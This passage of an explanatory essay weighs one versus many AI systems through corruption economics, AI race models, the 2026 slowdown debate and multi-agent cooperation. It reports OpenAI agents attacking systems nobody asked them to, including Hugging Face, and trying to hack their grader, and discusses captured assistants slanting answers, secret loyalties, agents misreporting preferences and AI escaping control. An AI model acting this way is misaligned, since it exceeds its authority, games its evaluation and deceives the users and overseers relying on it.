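A politician who needs only half of voters to miss a story may not have to silence every AI system. If voters relied on AI for news in the proportions Zou found, with 58% using ChatGPT, Besley and Prat's extended model implies that silencing ChatGPT would be enough as long as fewer than about 14% of voters were willing to switch to another system. Many people in Zou's survey divided their tasks between assistants, so silencing one would probably not work. But someone who uses a second assistant for programming may never ask it about politics.

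Other captors benefit from each user they influence, whatever the rest are told. A drug company that wants assistants to recommend its product earns money on every extra prescription, even if some assistants advise against the drug. No provider can demand a high price by being the last to agree, because the company can do without any one of them.

The number of systems the company buys depends largely on their sizes. Suppose that influencing every user would be worth 45 to the company, that providers charge 0.1 for each 1% of users, and that each deal costs another 5 to arrange and keep secret. Suppose also that most users would not notice the slant. A system with 58% of users is worth 26.1 to the company and costs 10.8, so the company buys it. A system with 10% of users is worth only 4.5 and costs 6. If no rival is larger than that, the company buys only the biggest system and influences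 more than half of all users with one deal. If ten systems each had a tenth of the users, the company would buy none.

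## When do several controllers take more than one would?

An AI system's controller can exploit users by overcharging them or serving them badly, even if it takes no money from a lobby. Competition usually limits this, but if people need several systems at once, separate controllers can leave them worse off than a single one would.

### Three ways to sell a permit

In *Corruption*, Shleifer and Vishny (1993) compared three ways of organising bribery. In the first, one boss controls every official who takes bribes. In the second, independent officials each sell a different permit, and the buyer needs all of them. In the third, several officials sell the same permit, so the buyer needs to pay only one.

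As an invented example, suppose that permits cost nothing to issue and that 100 − *P* people will build a house when bribes total *P* per house. A boss who controls all the permits collects *P*(100 − *P*), which is largest when *P* is 50. Fifty people then build, and the boss earns 2,500.

Now suppose each house needs a planning permit and a fire permit, and two officials set their bribes separately. If the fire official charges *f*, the planning official earns *p*(100 − *f* − *p*) from a bribe of *p*, and does best by charging (100 − *f*)/2. The fire official does the same calculation, so both end up charging 33.3. Builders pay 66.7 per house, and the officials earn 2,222 between them. They would earn more if they each charged 25, but then either could gain by raising the bribe to 37.5, because part of the loss from having fewer builders would fall on the other. With *n* permits, each controlled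 by a separate official, each bribe is 100/(*n* + 1) and the total is 100*n*/(*n* + 1).

If the officials all sell the same permit, one who charges a bribe of 20 loses every customer to one who charges 19, and this undercutting continues until the bribe falls to zero.

| Who sells the permits | Total bribe per house | Houses built | Officials' total income |
|---|---|---|---|
| One boss | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
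| Two officials, different permits | 66.7 | 33.3 | 2,222 |
| Four officials, different permits | 80 | 20 | 1,600 |
| Rivals selling the same permit | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Economists call the different permits complements, because a builder needs all of them, and the identical permits substitutes, because one can replace another. Dividing control shrinks the prize in both cases. But with complements it also leaves builders worse off, so a smaller prize doesn't always mean people are better off.

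The same problem could arise if a government split a health planner by task. Suppose one AI system diagnoses patients, another approves spending, a third books operations and a fourth prescribes drugs, each under its own controller. If every controller demanded a fee, or more personal data than the job required, patients would have to satisfy all four. If each system did the whole job instead, the four would have to compete for patients.

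Complements do have an advantage when their controllers are honest. Sicotte's proposal to make shipping alliances get approval from two agencies would let either agency stop a harmful deal. But if both agencies sold their approval, each would add its own charge.

### Bandits who stay

The economist Mancur Olson (1993) made a similar argument about rulers in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*. In the 1920s the Chinese warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed the people in his territory, but he also suppressed bandits and defeated the army of a roving bandit called White Wolf. Most of his subjects apparently preferred him to the bandits. Olson reasoned that a roving bandit has little reason to leave anything behind, since somebody else will probably take it. A stationary bandit, with a monopoly on theft in one place, does better by leaving people enough to make work worthwhile.

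Suppose farmers would grow 100 sacks of grain if they could keep it all, and proportionately less if they expected to keep less. A ruler who takes half the crop gets 25 of the 50 sacks they grow. If three bandits instead pass through in turn, and each takes half of what is left, the farmers keep only an eighth of the crop, so they grow 12.5 sacks and the bandits get about 10.9 between them. The ruler takes a smaller share than the bandits but ends up with more grain. The bandits resemble officials who each sell a different permit, because the farmers have to satisfy all of them.

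Skaperdas (2001), in *The political economy of organized crime*, argues that competition between gangs that sell protection makes people worse off, unlike competition in ordinary markets. The gangs' product is the threat of force, which they can turn on their customers. He cites reports that, after the chaos that followed the Soviet collapse, it had become somewhat clearer by 1998 which local boss people in Russia had to pay.

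Olson calls a ruler's stake in the whole economy an "encompassing interest". A ruler who receives a third of any increase in national income will pay for a road if the road raises that income by at least three times its cost. Narrow groups have much less reason to care about everyone else. A typical American lobby represents less than 1% of the country's earning capacity, so it has an incentive to keep seeking favours until they cost society at least a hundred times what the lobby gains.

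This weakens Olson's argument as a defence of a single AI planner. A controller who shared in the whole country's income would have some reason for restraint, but a drug company that captured the planner would still care mainly about its drugs. It would therefore act like a narrow lobby with power over the whole health service.

### Sharing the damage to trust

Some kinds of corruption also make people more cautious, which reduces the opportunities for everyone who is corrupt. *Organized vs. Competitive Corruption* (Celentani and Ganuza, 2001) models officials who take bribes to let contractors deliver less than they promised. If a city expects a lot of this, it orders less ambitious work, which leaves less to steal. An individual official ignores that effect, but a syndicate that controls all the officials takes it into account, so it allows fewer corrupt deals and charges more for each.

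This differs from Shleifer and Vishny's account of complementary permits, in which a single boss charges less, so more people pay. The two models give different reasons to prefer organised corruption. Data on the number and size of bribes could help show which model fits a particular country.

The American Mafia faced a comparable problem with violence. *The Industrial Organization of the Mafia*, which draws on declassified FBI reports, argues that members were too ready to settle disputes violently because part of the harm from the resulting police investigations fell on other members. The organisation addressed this with a hierarchy of bosses and internal courts.

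AI providers could damage users' trust in much the same way. If people came to expect slanted answers from every assistant, they would stop asking AI about important decisions, and all the providers would lose business. A provider with a tenth of the users would bear only about a tenth of that loss, so it might accept an advertiser's money to slant its answers when a sole provider would refuse. This assumes users blame AI systems in general. If they can tell which provider misled them, that provider bears more of the loss.

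### When a monopolist has no reason to hold back

A ruler has more reason for restraint if he expects to stay in power. Olson's theory predicts that an autocrat will seize any asset worth more than the tax it will yield during the rest of his reign. Ignoring interest, a ruler who expects to last ten years gains by seizing a field worth 100 that yields 5 a year in tax, but a ruler who expects to last thirty years gains more by taxing it. A minister who expects to lose control of an AI planner at the next election, or a company that expects a rival to overtake its model within a year, may likewise prefer quick gains to lasting trust.

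An absolute ruler's promise to behave well doesn't solve the problem, because no court can enforce it. Olson knew of no long succession of such rulers who all respected property and contracts.

The ruler also has to want something that restraint will bring. In Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), Tyler Cowen objected that Olson largely treats a stationary bandit as a profit-maximiser, which Stalin and Mao may not have been. Olson did recognise that rulers spend heavily on military power and prestige, but his model barely covers a ruler who would accept a poorer country in exchange for political control. Someone who captured an AI planner to spread an ideology might care little about losing money.

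Olson argues that even a patient, money-minded autocrat takes more than a democratic majority would. Suppose the tax rate is one-third, and raising one more dollar in tax would reduce national income by three dollars. The autocrat would lose a dollar of other tax revenue and break even. A majority that also earned a third of the national income in the market would lose that dollar and a dollar of market income, so it would prefer a lower rate. A single planner that answered to a broad majority would have more reason to limit what it takes than one that answered to nobody.

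### A monopoly in harmful goods

People usually object that monopolies sell less at a higher price. Buchanan (1972), in *Defense of Organized Crime*, pointed out that this is an advantage when the product is harmful. He also argued that it costs the police less to watch and control crime when a few groups are responsible for most of it. Eight years later, he and Brennan made the case for competing governments.

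AI systems that manipulate people on behalf of paying customers seem to fit this argument. Suppose political campaigns pay for AI that finds each voter's fears and exploits them. Running it costs 20 per campaign, and 100 − *P* campaigns will buy it at a price of *P*. Competing suppliers would charge 20 and sell to 80 campaigns. A monopolist would charge 60 and sell to 40, making a profit of 1,600. A competing provider might also offer harmful features, such as the undressed images xAI's Grok produced, partly to win users from other companies, whereas a monopolist would have no rivals' customers to attract.

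But the profit of 1,600 is a new prize, which the monopolist would spend money to protect. The monopolist could end up capturing the authorities that were supposed to control it. In *Police Corruption and Criminal Monopoly*, Sisk (1982) accepts that a monopoly reduces crimes such as illegal gambling, but thinks that the bribes criminals pay for permission to operate are likely to make the police their accomplices. Skaperdas describes an extreme case in Mexico. In 1996 the government put an army general, Gutiérrez Rebollo, in charge of its war on drugs, and the United States praised the choice. He turned out to be on the payroll of the Juárez cartel, and the drug raids that had built his reputation were directed at its rival in Tijuana.

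A monopoly also has to keep others out. Attempts to suppress one can backfire. In a model by Marceau and Mongrain (2022), tougher enforcement sometimes increases both the number of competing gangs and their total output. Colombia's cocaine trade continued after its cartels broke up, and Mexican groups took over much of the shipping, according to Skaperdas. A monopoly in manipulative AI would probably be even harder to keep, because anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model.

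Manipulation also differs from drugs in how the harm adds up. Doubling drug sales may roughly double the harm, but campaigns on opposite sides can partly cancel each other out, much as the drug makers' biases did in Collina and colleagues' model. Eighty campaigns divided evenly between two parties might therefore distort an election less than 40 that all favour one. A monopolist might even earn more by selling to only one party. And a government that used the system for its own propaganda would have no reason to restrict that use, because it would want to persuade as many people as possible.

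### Rivals who bend the rules

Competition can also favour dishonest suppliers. Basu, in *When Competition Corrupts*, considers firms that cut costs through corruption, perhaps by paying a bribe to avoid installing environmental safeguards that the law requires. Suppose an honest firm spends 10 on each unit, including 3 for the safeguards, and a dishonest one instead pays a bribe of 1 per unit, so its cost is 8. Both can survive if the price is 12. If stronger competition pushes the price down to 9, the honest firm has to close or start paying bribes.

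AI companies might face similar pressure if a rival bribed an inspector to approve a model without the required safety tests. Competition doesn't make bribery inevitable, because customers may pay more for a system they trust, and penalties can cancel the saving. In the example, a one-in-ten chance of a fine of more than 20 per unit would make bribery unprofitable. *On the relation between corruption and market competition* (2022) cites a growing number of empirical studies that suggest corruption and competition each increase the other. These studies make Basu's theory more plausible, but they don't show that the cost advantage he describes explains the relationship.

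Rival officials can also weaken rules. *Does Introduction of Bureaucratic Competition Reduce Corruption in Public Service Delivery?* (Banerjee and Mukherjee, 2015) models factories that need a licence and are supposed to buy clean technology first. Suppose the licence is worth 100, the technology costs 40, and half of all officials are honest. A refusal delays the licence and makes it worth 10% less. With only one official, the factory applies without the technology. It pays a bribe of 50 if the official is corrupt and buys the technology if the official is honest.

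With many officials, the model's formulas imply that the factory never cleans up. It goes from one official to the next until it finds a corrupt one, who can charge only about 15. Bribes are smaller, but the factory now always pays one. Competition helps a factory that has already obeyed the law, since a corrupt official can extort only about 6 from it instead of 50.

Someone who wants an AI system's help with a fraud can try several systems in the same way, and needs only one to agree. If each of ten systems independently refuses 90% of such requests, a person who tries all ten will get help about 65% of the time.

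### Sorting AI systems

Two AI systems are substitutes if people use one more when the other doubles its price or starts to favour an advertiser, and complements if they use it less. ChatGPT and Claude are substitutes for someone who wants help with a letter. A personal agent and the email service it depends on are complements, as are chips, cloud computing and the models that run on them.

The answer depends on whether the task requires more than one system. A software company may need one model to write code and another to check it. The doctor in Collina and colleagues' model needs assistants with opposite biases. If the assistants' makers charged separately for access, each could exploit the doctor's need for both, even though the drugs are substitutes.

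The answer also depends on what the buyer requires. Two systems that assess benefit claims are substitutes when a ministry will pick one of them. They become complements if the ministry requires both to approve every claim, and a claimant who fails either check then gets nothing.

When a service harms outsiders, the ranking of the arrangements can reverse. In the permit example, rivals selling the same permit allow 100 houses, one boss allows 50, and four officials selling different permits allow only 20. If the houses would flood the neighbours, 20 is the best of those results. For the same reason, the public may benefit if a fraudster needs a language model, a payment service and a messaging platform, whose providers can each refuse separately.

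## Do rival developers race and fail to coordinate?

Companies building rival AI systems each have a reason to finish first. If they gain speed by taking less care, their rivalry could cause a disaster that a single developer would have avoided. The rival systems may also do harm after release by failing to cooperate with one another. Both problems are reasons against having many competing systems, even if competition makes control less attractive to capture.

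### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.8 creates a 20% risk, whatever safety levels the other teams chose.

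A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival's AI works, each losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. This ranges from 0, when nobody minds who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When *µ* is larger, the teams' capabilities are further apart, so skill matters more and a team gains less by cutting safety.

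In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose they all choose the same *s*, and then one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of watching a rival win is worth *se*. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of *ε*. Cutting safety stops paying when

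*se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = *µ*/(*en*),

or full safety if that comes to more than 1. With *µ* and *e* both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2. The risk of disaster therefore rises from 50% to 80%. With more teams in the race, each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by making its own AI riskier, but it gains just as much from a small increase in speed.

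If everyone knows every team's capability, the leader only has to discourage the second-place team from overtaking. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead and chooses a safety level of *s*. The second team could overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − 0.3, which would give it an expected payoff of about *s* − 0.3. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*, so overtaking isn't worthwhile as long as *s* is no more than 0.3/*e*. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of 0.3 if *e* is 1, and 0.6 if *e* is 0.5.

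In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability, and weaker teams take more risks to make up for their weakness. The formulas give these risks of disaster, first with two teams and then with five:

| Setting | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| *µ* = 1, *e* = 1 | 50%, then 80% | 67%, then 83% | 67%, then 83% |
| *µ* = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0%, then 60% | 56%, then 72% | 42%, then 67% |
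| *µ* = 5, *e* = 0.5 | 0%, then 0% | 3.0%, then 1.3% | 10%, then 22% |

Less enmity between teams always makes the race safer, and so does making skill more important. Knowing more about teams' capabilities makes it more dangerous, which Armstrong and colleagues had not expected. Extra teams usually increase the risk, so Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. Extra teams reduce the risk when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. The researchers think dividing a team would help only in very specific situations, and the new teams would have to stay ignorant of each other's capabilities.

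The model leaves out customers who would pay more for a safe system and regulators who could stop an unsafe one. It also assumes that taking more care always slows a developer down. Its most important assumption for the choice between one AI system and several is that the first AI will transform the world, which makes finishing second much worse than finishing first.

### What coming second costs

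In this model, *e* measures how much a team loses by coming second, so it depends on what the winner can do afterwards. If the first company to reach some capability can dominate or buy the others, there will be several rivals only until one of them wins. The prize for winning is then still large, and companies compete for it by working faster.

Under the lottery formula, four lobbies spent 15 in total when users could leave and the five prizes shrank from 20 to 4 each. If five developers instead compete for a single prize of 100 that goes to whoever finishes first, the same formula gives total spending of 80 on speed. Some of that money pays for useful research, so it is less wasteful than lobbying. But the 80 does not include the safety the developers give up, and the race may only delay the lobbying, because it ends with a single system whose objective is worth 100 to anyone who can capture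 it.

The race is much less dangerous if several systems survive it and users can switch between them, because a company that finishes second still has a business. With five teams and *µ* at 1, lowering *e* from 1 to 0.1 cuts the risk from 80% to zero when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and from 83% to 22% when every team knows all of them.

AI companies describe the prize as large. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a $30 trillion addressable market. That figure is revenue Anthropic might compete for and could share with other companies, not a rent. Anthropic has also argued that democracies must lead in AI because the leading countries can shape the rules and norms that govern it. Coming second may therefore seem worse to a government than to a company.

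### One Western project or several?

If racing is the problem, merging the developers' projects is an obvious remedy. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines this remedy for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work better than people can. It compares having several projects with having one, which the US government might create by merging them or by shutting down all but the leading one.

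A single project would have no Western competitor to race against, though teams inside it might still compete. Forethought doubts that this would reduce racing by much, because a government could also regulate several projects. Competition can also push companies towards safety. It gives them reason to look for faults in one another's systems, publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and build safer products if customers want and can recognise them.

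The effect of a single Western project on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling the West's computing power might speed up its progress and lengthen its lead, and a country with a long lead can slow down when the work becomes dangerous and still stay ahead. In the race model, too, a leader who is further ahead chooses more safety. But China might pool its own resources in response, or try to slow the United States by blockading Taiwan. A single project would probably also be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and politicians who had created it to beat China might find it hard to stop at the crucial moment.

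A single project could also be either easier or harder to protect from theft than several separate ones. It would have fewer systems to defend and closer access to the government's best protection, but it would be a more valuable target, and spies might attack it earlier and harder. If it grew larger than all the separate projects combined, it might also have more staff and buildings to protect.

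Forethought is more confident that merging would concentrate power. Without rival experts to expose wrongdoing, it would be easier to give the AI a secret loyalty to a particular person or group. A monopoly would also have less reason to sell its best models widely, and it would work more closely with the government. The project's designers could try to prevent abuse by letting many companies adapt and sell its models, or by barring it from political lobbying. But a powerful project might later ignore these policies, whereas a competing company has to please customers to survive.

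Forethought finds the balance very unclear, but concludes that centralising is probably bad overall because it would concentrate power. It also thinks that whether there is one project or several matters less than how well people design them.

Several readers disagreed. One compared building an AI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains some disastrous ones, so each extra project adds a draw. If each project has an independent 2% chance of producing a catastrophic system, five projects have a 9.6% chance of producing at least one. The race model doesn't capture this danger because it ignores every AI except the winner's. The objection assumes that the good systems couldn't contain a bad one, whereas Maskara's proposal for many strong rivals that watch one another assumes they could.

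Another reader pointed out that who controls a powerful AI matters only if people can control it at all. Someone who thinks an AI is likely to escape control should care more about caution and less about concentrated power. Forethought replies in effect that a merger would not reduce the risk of escape much, because it would provoke China to speed up.

Readers also disagreed about whether centralising would slow progress. One thought it would do so greatly, as it supposedly did in nuclear fusion after the 1960s. Another replied that fusion was held up by a lack of better materials. If a merger does slow progress, separate projects would have more dangerous systems than a merged project on the same date, so the two arrangements should be compared at the same level of capability instead.

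Other, more practical objections were that several projects might be only as secure as the weakest of them, and that a government might put somebody reckless in charge of a single project. One reader suggested a compromise in which a single project does the basic training and safety testing, and more than five companies turn the result into products. Users could then choose between providers, but anyone who captured the basic training might influence all the products.

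### Can competitors agree to slow down?

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies described their employers' position much as Armstrong and colleagues had. In an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", they wrote that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post on the blog thezvi, reprints the text and counts 1,224 signatories. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a joint slowdown possible, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the request. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by cheating, although both would gain if neither did.

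The race model quantifies that dilemma. When two teams have no information about capabilities and *µ* and *e* are both 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.25. If both kept a promise of full safety, each would expect 0.5. But if one secretly cut its safety to about 0.82, it would win two-thirds of the time and expect 0.54, while the other team would expect only 0.33. If *e* were 0.5, neither team would cut safety, so they wouldn't need an agreement.

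On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a way to check such promises. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had also tried to hack the program grading their work. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm might take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

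The plan had three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with much the same access as employees, as bank supervisors sometimes do. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, but the other two depend on other parties.

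Within nine hours, Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had all expressed support for a slowdown, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Their agreement is weaker evidence of cooperation than it looks, because every player in a prisoner's dilemma wants the others to hold back, whatever it intends to do itself. Karpf pointed out that the company calling for a slowdown was the one winning the race, and a leader may gain from a rule that slows everyone.

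David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily and said that refusing would expose the proposal as a bid for regulatory capture. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and an agreement to hold back a product can look like a cartel. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. The same agreement could both reduce the risk of disaster and protect the largest companies' profits, so evidence of one motive doesn't rule out the other.

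Competition from China limits what the companies could achieve even if they were sincere. Amodei accepted that American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead. If they are six months ahead, they can spend up to six months on extra safety work before projects that have made no such promise catch up. Berkowitz found nobody in China making similar calls for restraint.

Companies' actions are better evidence than their statements. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from the general public. Meyer reports in *The Pace We Didn't Plan For* that 11 American organisations and Britain's AI Security Institute received access, and that the model had found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used operating systems and browsers. Anthropic gave up sales to give defenders time to repair those flaws, so competition had not made restraint impossible. In June,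 however, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The safeguards may have made it safe enough to release, or Anthropic may not have wanted to give its rivals more time, and the dates fit both explanations.

Government export controls then forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks, according to Fortune (2026), and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because officials thought it had similar capabilities. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes this as improvised regulation by an administration that publicly opposed regulating AI. The intervention slowed two competitors without an agreement between them, though only briefly and in one country.

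OpenAI's behaviour was also mixed. After the attack on Hugging Face, it paused parts of its work on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved aligning and monitoring AI well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. Yet OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports. A few days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked for both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

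By the end of November, the companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House, and Amodei had published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposed legislation. But VandeHei and Allen (2026) point out in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that eleven weeks after the first essay there were no new laws and no real enforcement. They also report that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. This is the clearest sign of a company slowing down to its own disadvantage, though six weeks is a short delay and Anthropic may have lost little if no rival was close behind. The record so far suggests that competitors can hold back briefly on their own, but that nobody has yet found a way to make them all do it for long.

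### When the systems themselves have to cooperate

Even a safe race could leave the world with many AI agents whose interactions cause harm. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts such failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In the first two, agents fail to cooperate when they should, while in collusion they cooperate when they should be competing.

Agents can fail to coordinate even when they all have the same goal. Suppose two AI systems with the same goal send ambulances to whichever hospital has more free beds. If that hospital has 20 free beds and each system sends it 20 patients, 20 of the 40 patients will have no bed. A shared booking record would solve this, because neither system gains by ignoring it.

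Conflict is harder to solve, because each agent gains by doing what harms the group. A game in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) gives exact payoffs. Ten players share a pool of 100 units, and each may take up to 10. Whatever remains triples in value, and the players divide it equally. If player *i* takes *x*ᵢ and all ten take *X* between them, player *i* receives

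*x*ᵢ + 3(100 − *X*)/10.

The players could be ten competing AI medical assistants, and the pool could be the effectiveness of antibiotics, which falls as bacteria become resistant. Patients like an assistant that readily recommends antibiotics, so each assistant gains by using some of the pool. If they all hold back, each gets 30. If one takes 10 units while the rest hold back, it gets 37 and each of the others gets 27. Each unit it takes gives it 1 and reduces its return from the pool by only 0.3, while the other nine lose 2.7 between them. If all ten take 10 units for this reason, nothing remains in the pool and each gets 10.

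A single planner that counted everyone's gains would leave the pool alone and produce 300 in total, compared with 100 under unrestrained rivalry. Its controller could keep up to 200 of that and people would still be no worse off than with the ten rivals. Where shared resources matter this much, even a partly captured planner may serve people better than honest competitors that can't coordinate.

Rivals can do better if they meet repeatedly and see what the others take, because they can then punish cheating. Suppose each holds back until somebody takes from the pool, after which they all take the maximum in every round. An assistant that cheats gains 7 once and then loses 20 in every later round, so cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of another round is always at least 26%. But this punishment falls on everyone, and a single mistake could trigger it.

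AI agents have often failed to cooperate in experiments. GovSim, a 2024 simulation, asked groups of agents to share a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution, and *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of models sustained the resource. Most failed because they did not work out the long-term effects of what they took, and in other work agents did better when they explicitly considered future consequences. Today's models reason far better than those of 2024, so GovSim is a poor guide to them. But better reasoning may not be enough, since an agent that understands the antibiotics game perfectly will still take 10 units if it plays only once. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites later experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably lead to cooperation, and capable models sometimes failed even when they would have lost nothing by coordinating.

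The rules agents operate under may affect cooperation as much as the models do. *CoopEval* (2026) tests arrangements meant to sustain cooperation, including one in which agents meet new partners each round and can see how those partners behaved before. A market with many AI systems could share such records of past behavior without putting one planner in charge.

### Can AI agents bargain instead?

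Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* in a personal capacity, thinks AI could make decentralised cooperation much easier. Krier starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that people can deal with many harms privately if bargaining is cheap enough. A factory and its neighbour can agree on a price for smoke that leaves both better off than either a ban or unlimited pollution would. With thousands of neighbours, finding them all, negotiating and enforcing a deal usually costs too much, so governments impose crude rules instead. Krier expects personal AI agents to remove most of that cost.

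In one of Krier's examples, a delivery truck's AI agent plans a route down a street where a child has asthma. Suppose a detour would cost £6. If 20 households each ask for 20p to put up with the fumes, the agent pays £4 and sends the truck down the street. If the child's family asks for £5 instead of 20p, the total is £8.80 and the agent chooses the detour. No official has to know about the child, and there is no central objective for a haulage company to capture.

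This works well when a few people are affected or the amounts are small. Krier thinks it could also work for much larger groups, because the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost instantly, but large groups have other problems besides finding one another.

Suppose a factory could fit a filter for £1,000, and clean air is worth 50p to each of those 10,000 residents, or £5,000 in all. If the factory has the right to pollute, the residents have to raise the £1,000. An agent that served its user faithfully might falsely report that the user didn't mind the smoke, leaving the others to pay. If enough agents did this, the factory would never fit the filter, even though bargaining cost nothing. If the residents have a right to clean air, the factory fits the filter because that is cheaper than compensating them all. Krier says the starting rights are a political choice and mainly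 affect who ends up richer. With so many people involved, those rights can also determine whether the air is clean.

Giving everyone a veto causes the opposite problem, because any one party can hold out for a very large payment. In the antibiotics game, the ten assistants might agree to hold back only if all ten sign. Each of the first nine would gain 20 from the agreement, so the last could demand up to 180 for its signature. Peru's television owners could charge Montesinos so much for the same reason.

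Krier answers that homeowners facing a developer could each privately state the least they would accept, and software would turn the replies into a single offer at a common price. Krier's reasoning is that exaggerating would then risk losing the deal without increasing the payment. But the homeowner with the highest demand could still raise the common price by asking for more. A common price can also block a deal that would benefit everyone. Suppose the site is worth £1 million to the developer, 99 homeowners would accept £8,000 each and one needs £20,000. These amounts add up to £812,000, so a deal is possible in principle, but a common price high enough for everyone would cost £2 million. If the developer paid each homeowner a separate price, the deal could go ahead, but everybody would have a reason to exaggerate.

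Krier would therefore also charge people a regular tax on the price they claim. At 1%, someone who demanded £10 million in order to block a building would owe £100,000 a year. This makes bluffing expensive, but it also charges people who really value their homes that highly. A voluntary club also can't tax somebody who refuses to join.

Easier communication can also create new obstacles. One of Krier's readers objected that the effort of making a request often shows that the person means it. AI has made it easy to send many customised job applications, which makes it harder for employers to find the right people. Krier also expects users to abandon disloyal agents because switching costs will be almost zero, but AI users still face these costs.

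Enforcement matters even more than the number of people involved. If the truck's owner refuses to pay, Krier's proposal relies on money held in advance, reputation and finally the courts. He accepts that the state has to enforce contracts and protect basic rights, so his proposal resembles Brennan and Buchanan's federation, in which competition depends on a government above the competitors.

That government can break its own promises, since no court can force it to keep them. The economist Daron Acemoglu calls this the problem of the "political Coase theorem". Krier replies that public prices and automated audits would make theft by the state easier to see and more politically damaging. This may help in a democracy, but it gives less protection against a ruler who doesn't fear voters. Prices and audits also wouldn't enforce a promise between rival countries to slow down AI development. In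 the race example, each team would gladly sign an agreement worth 0.5 instead of 0.25. The agreement fails because a team that cheats expects 0.54 and no court can punish it, not because of bargaining costs.

Krier writes that the state must forbid actions that could threaten civilisation, and he does not claim that bargaining can prevent catastrophes. He writes that someone planning to release a deadly germ is not a market participant. A reckless race to build AI belongs in the same category if the disaster would be as bad as Armstrong and colleagues assume, because nobody could then pay for the damage.

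## Are rival AI systems independent of one another?

Rival AI systems can do harm by failing to cooperate, but also by behaving too much alike. A country might have five AI companies whose systems all make the same mistakes, rely on the same websites or avoid undercutting one another's prices. Counting the companies would then overstate how many independent systems people can choose from.

Suppose a lobby has a 0.2 chance of capturing each of five AI medical assistants, and a captured assistant hides a drug's side effect. If the five attempts succeed or fail independently, the lobby captures all five with probability 0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or about one in 3,000. If one shared input decides what all five assistants tell patients, the probability is 0.2. If three of the five assistants run on the same underlying model, the lobby needs only three separate successes, and the probability is 0.008.

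On average, the lobby captures one assistant in each of these cases, so a company that earns money from every extra prescription may gain as much from independent systems as from connected ones. The difference matters more to a patient who wants a second opinion. Suppose the patient thinks there is a 50% chance that the drug has the side effect, and every honest assistant would mention it if it did. If one assistant reports no side effect, the chance falls to one in six. If all five report none, it falls to about one in 3,000 when the assistants are independent, but stays at one in six when a shared input decides all their answers.

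Even a partly shared risk has a large effect. If a shared input has a 0.1 chance of slanting all five assistants, and the rest of the risk is separate for each, the chance that all five are slanted is still about 0.1.

### Similar models, similar mistakes

Many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm is called algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can destroy. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse even without a rare shock of this kind, and even if it is more accurate than what it replaces.

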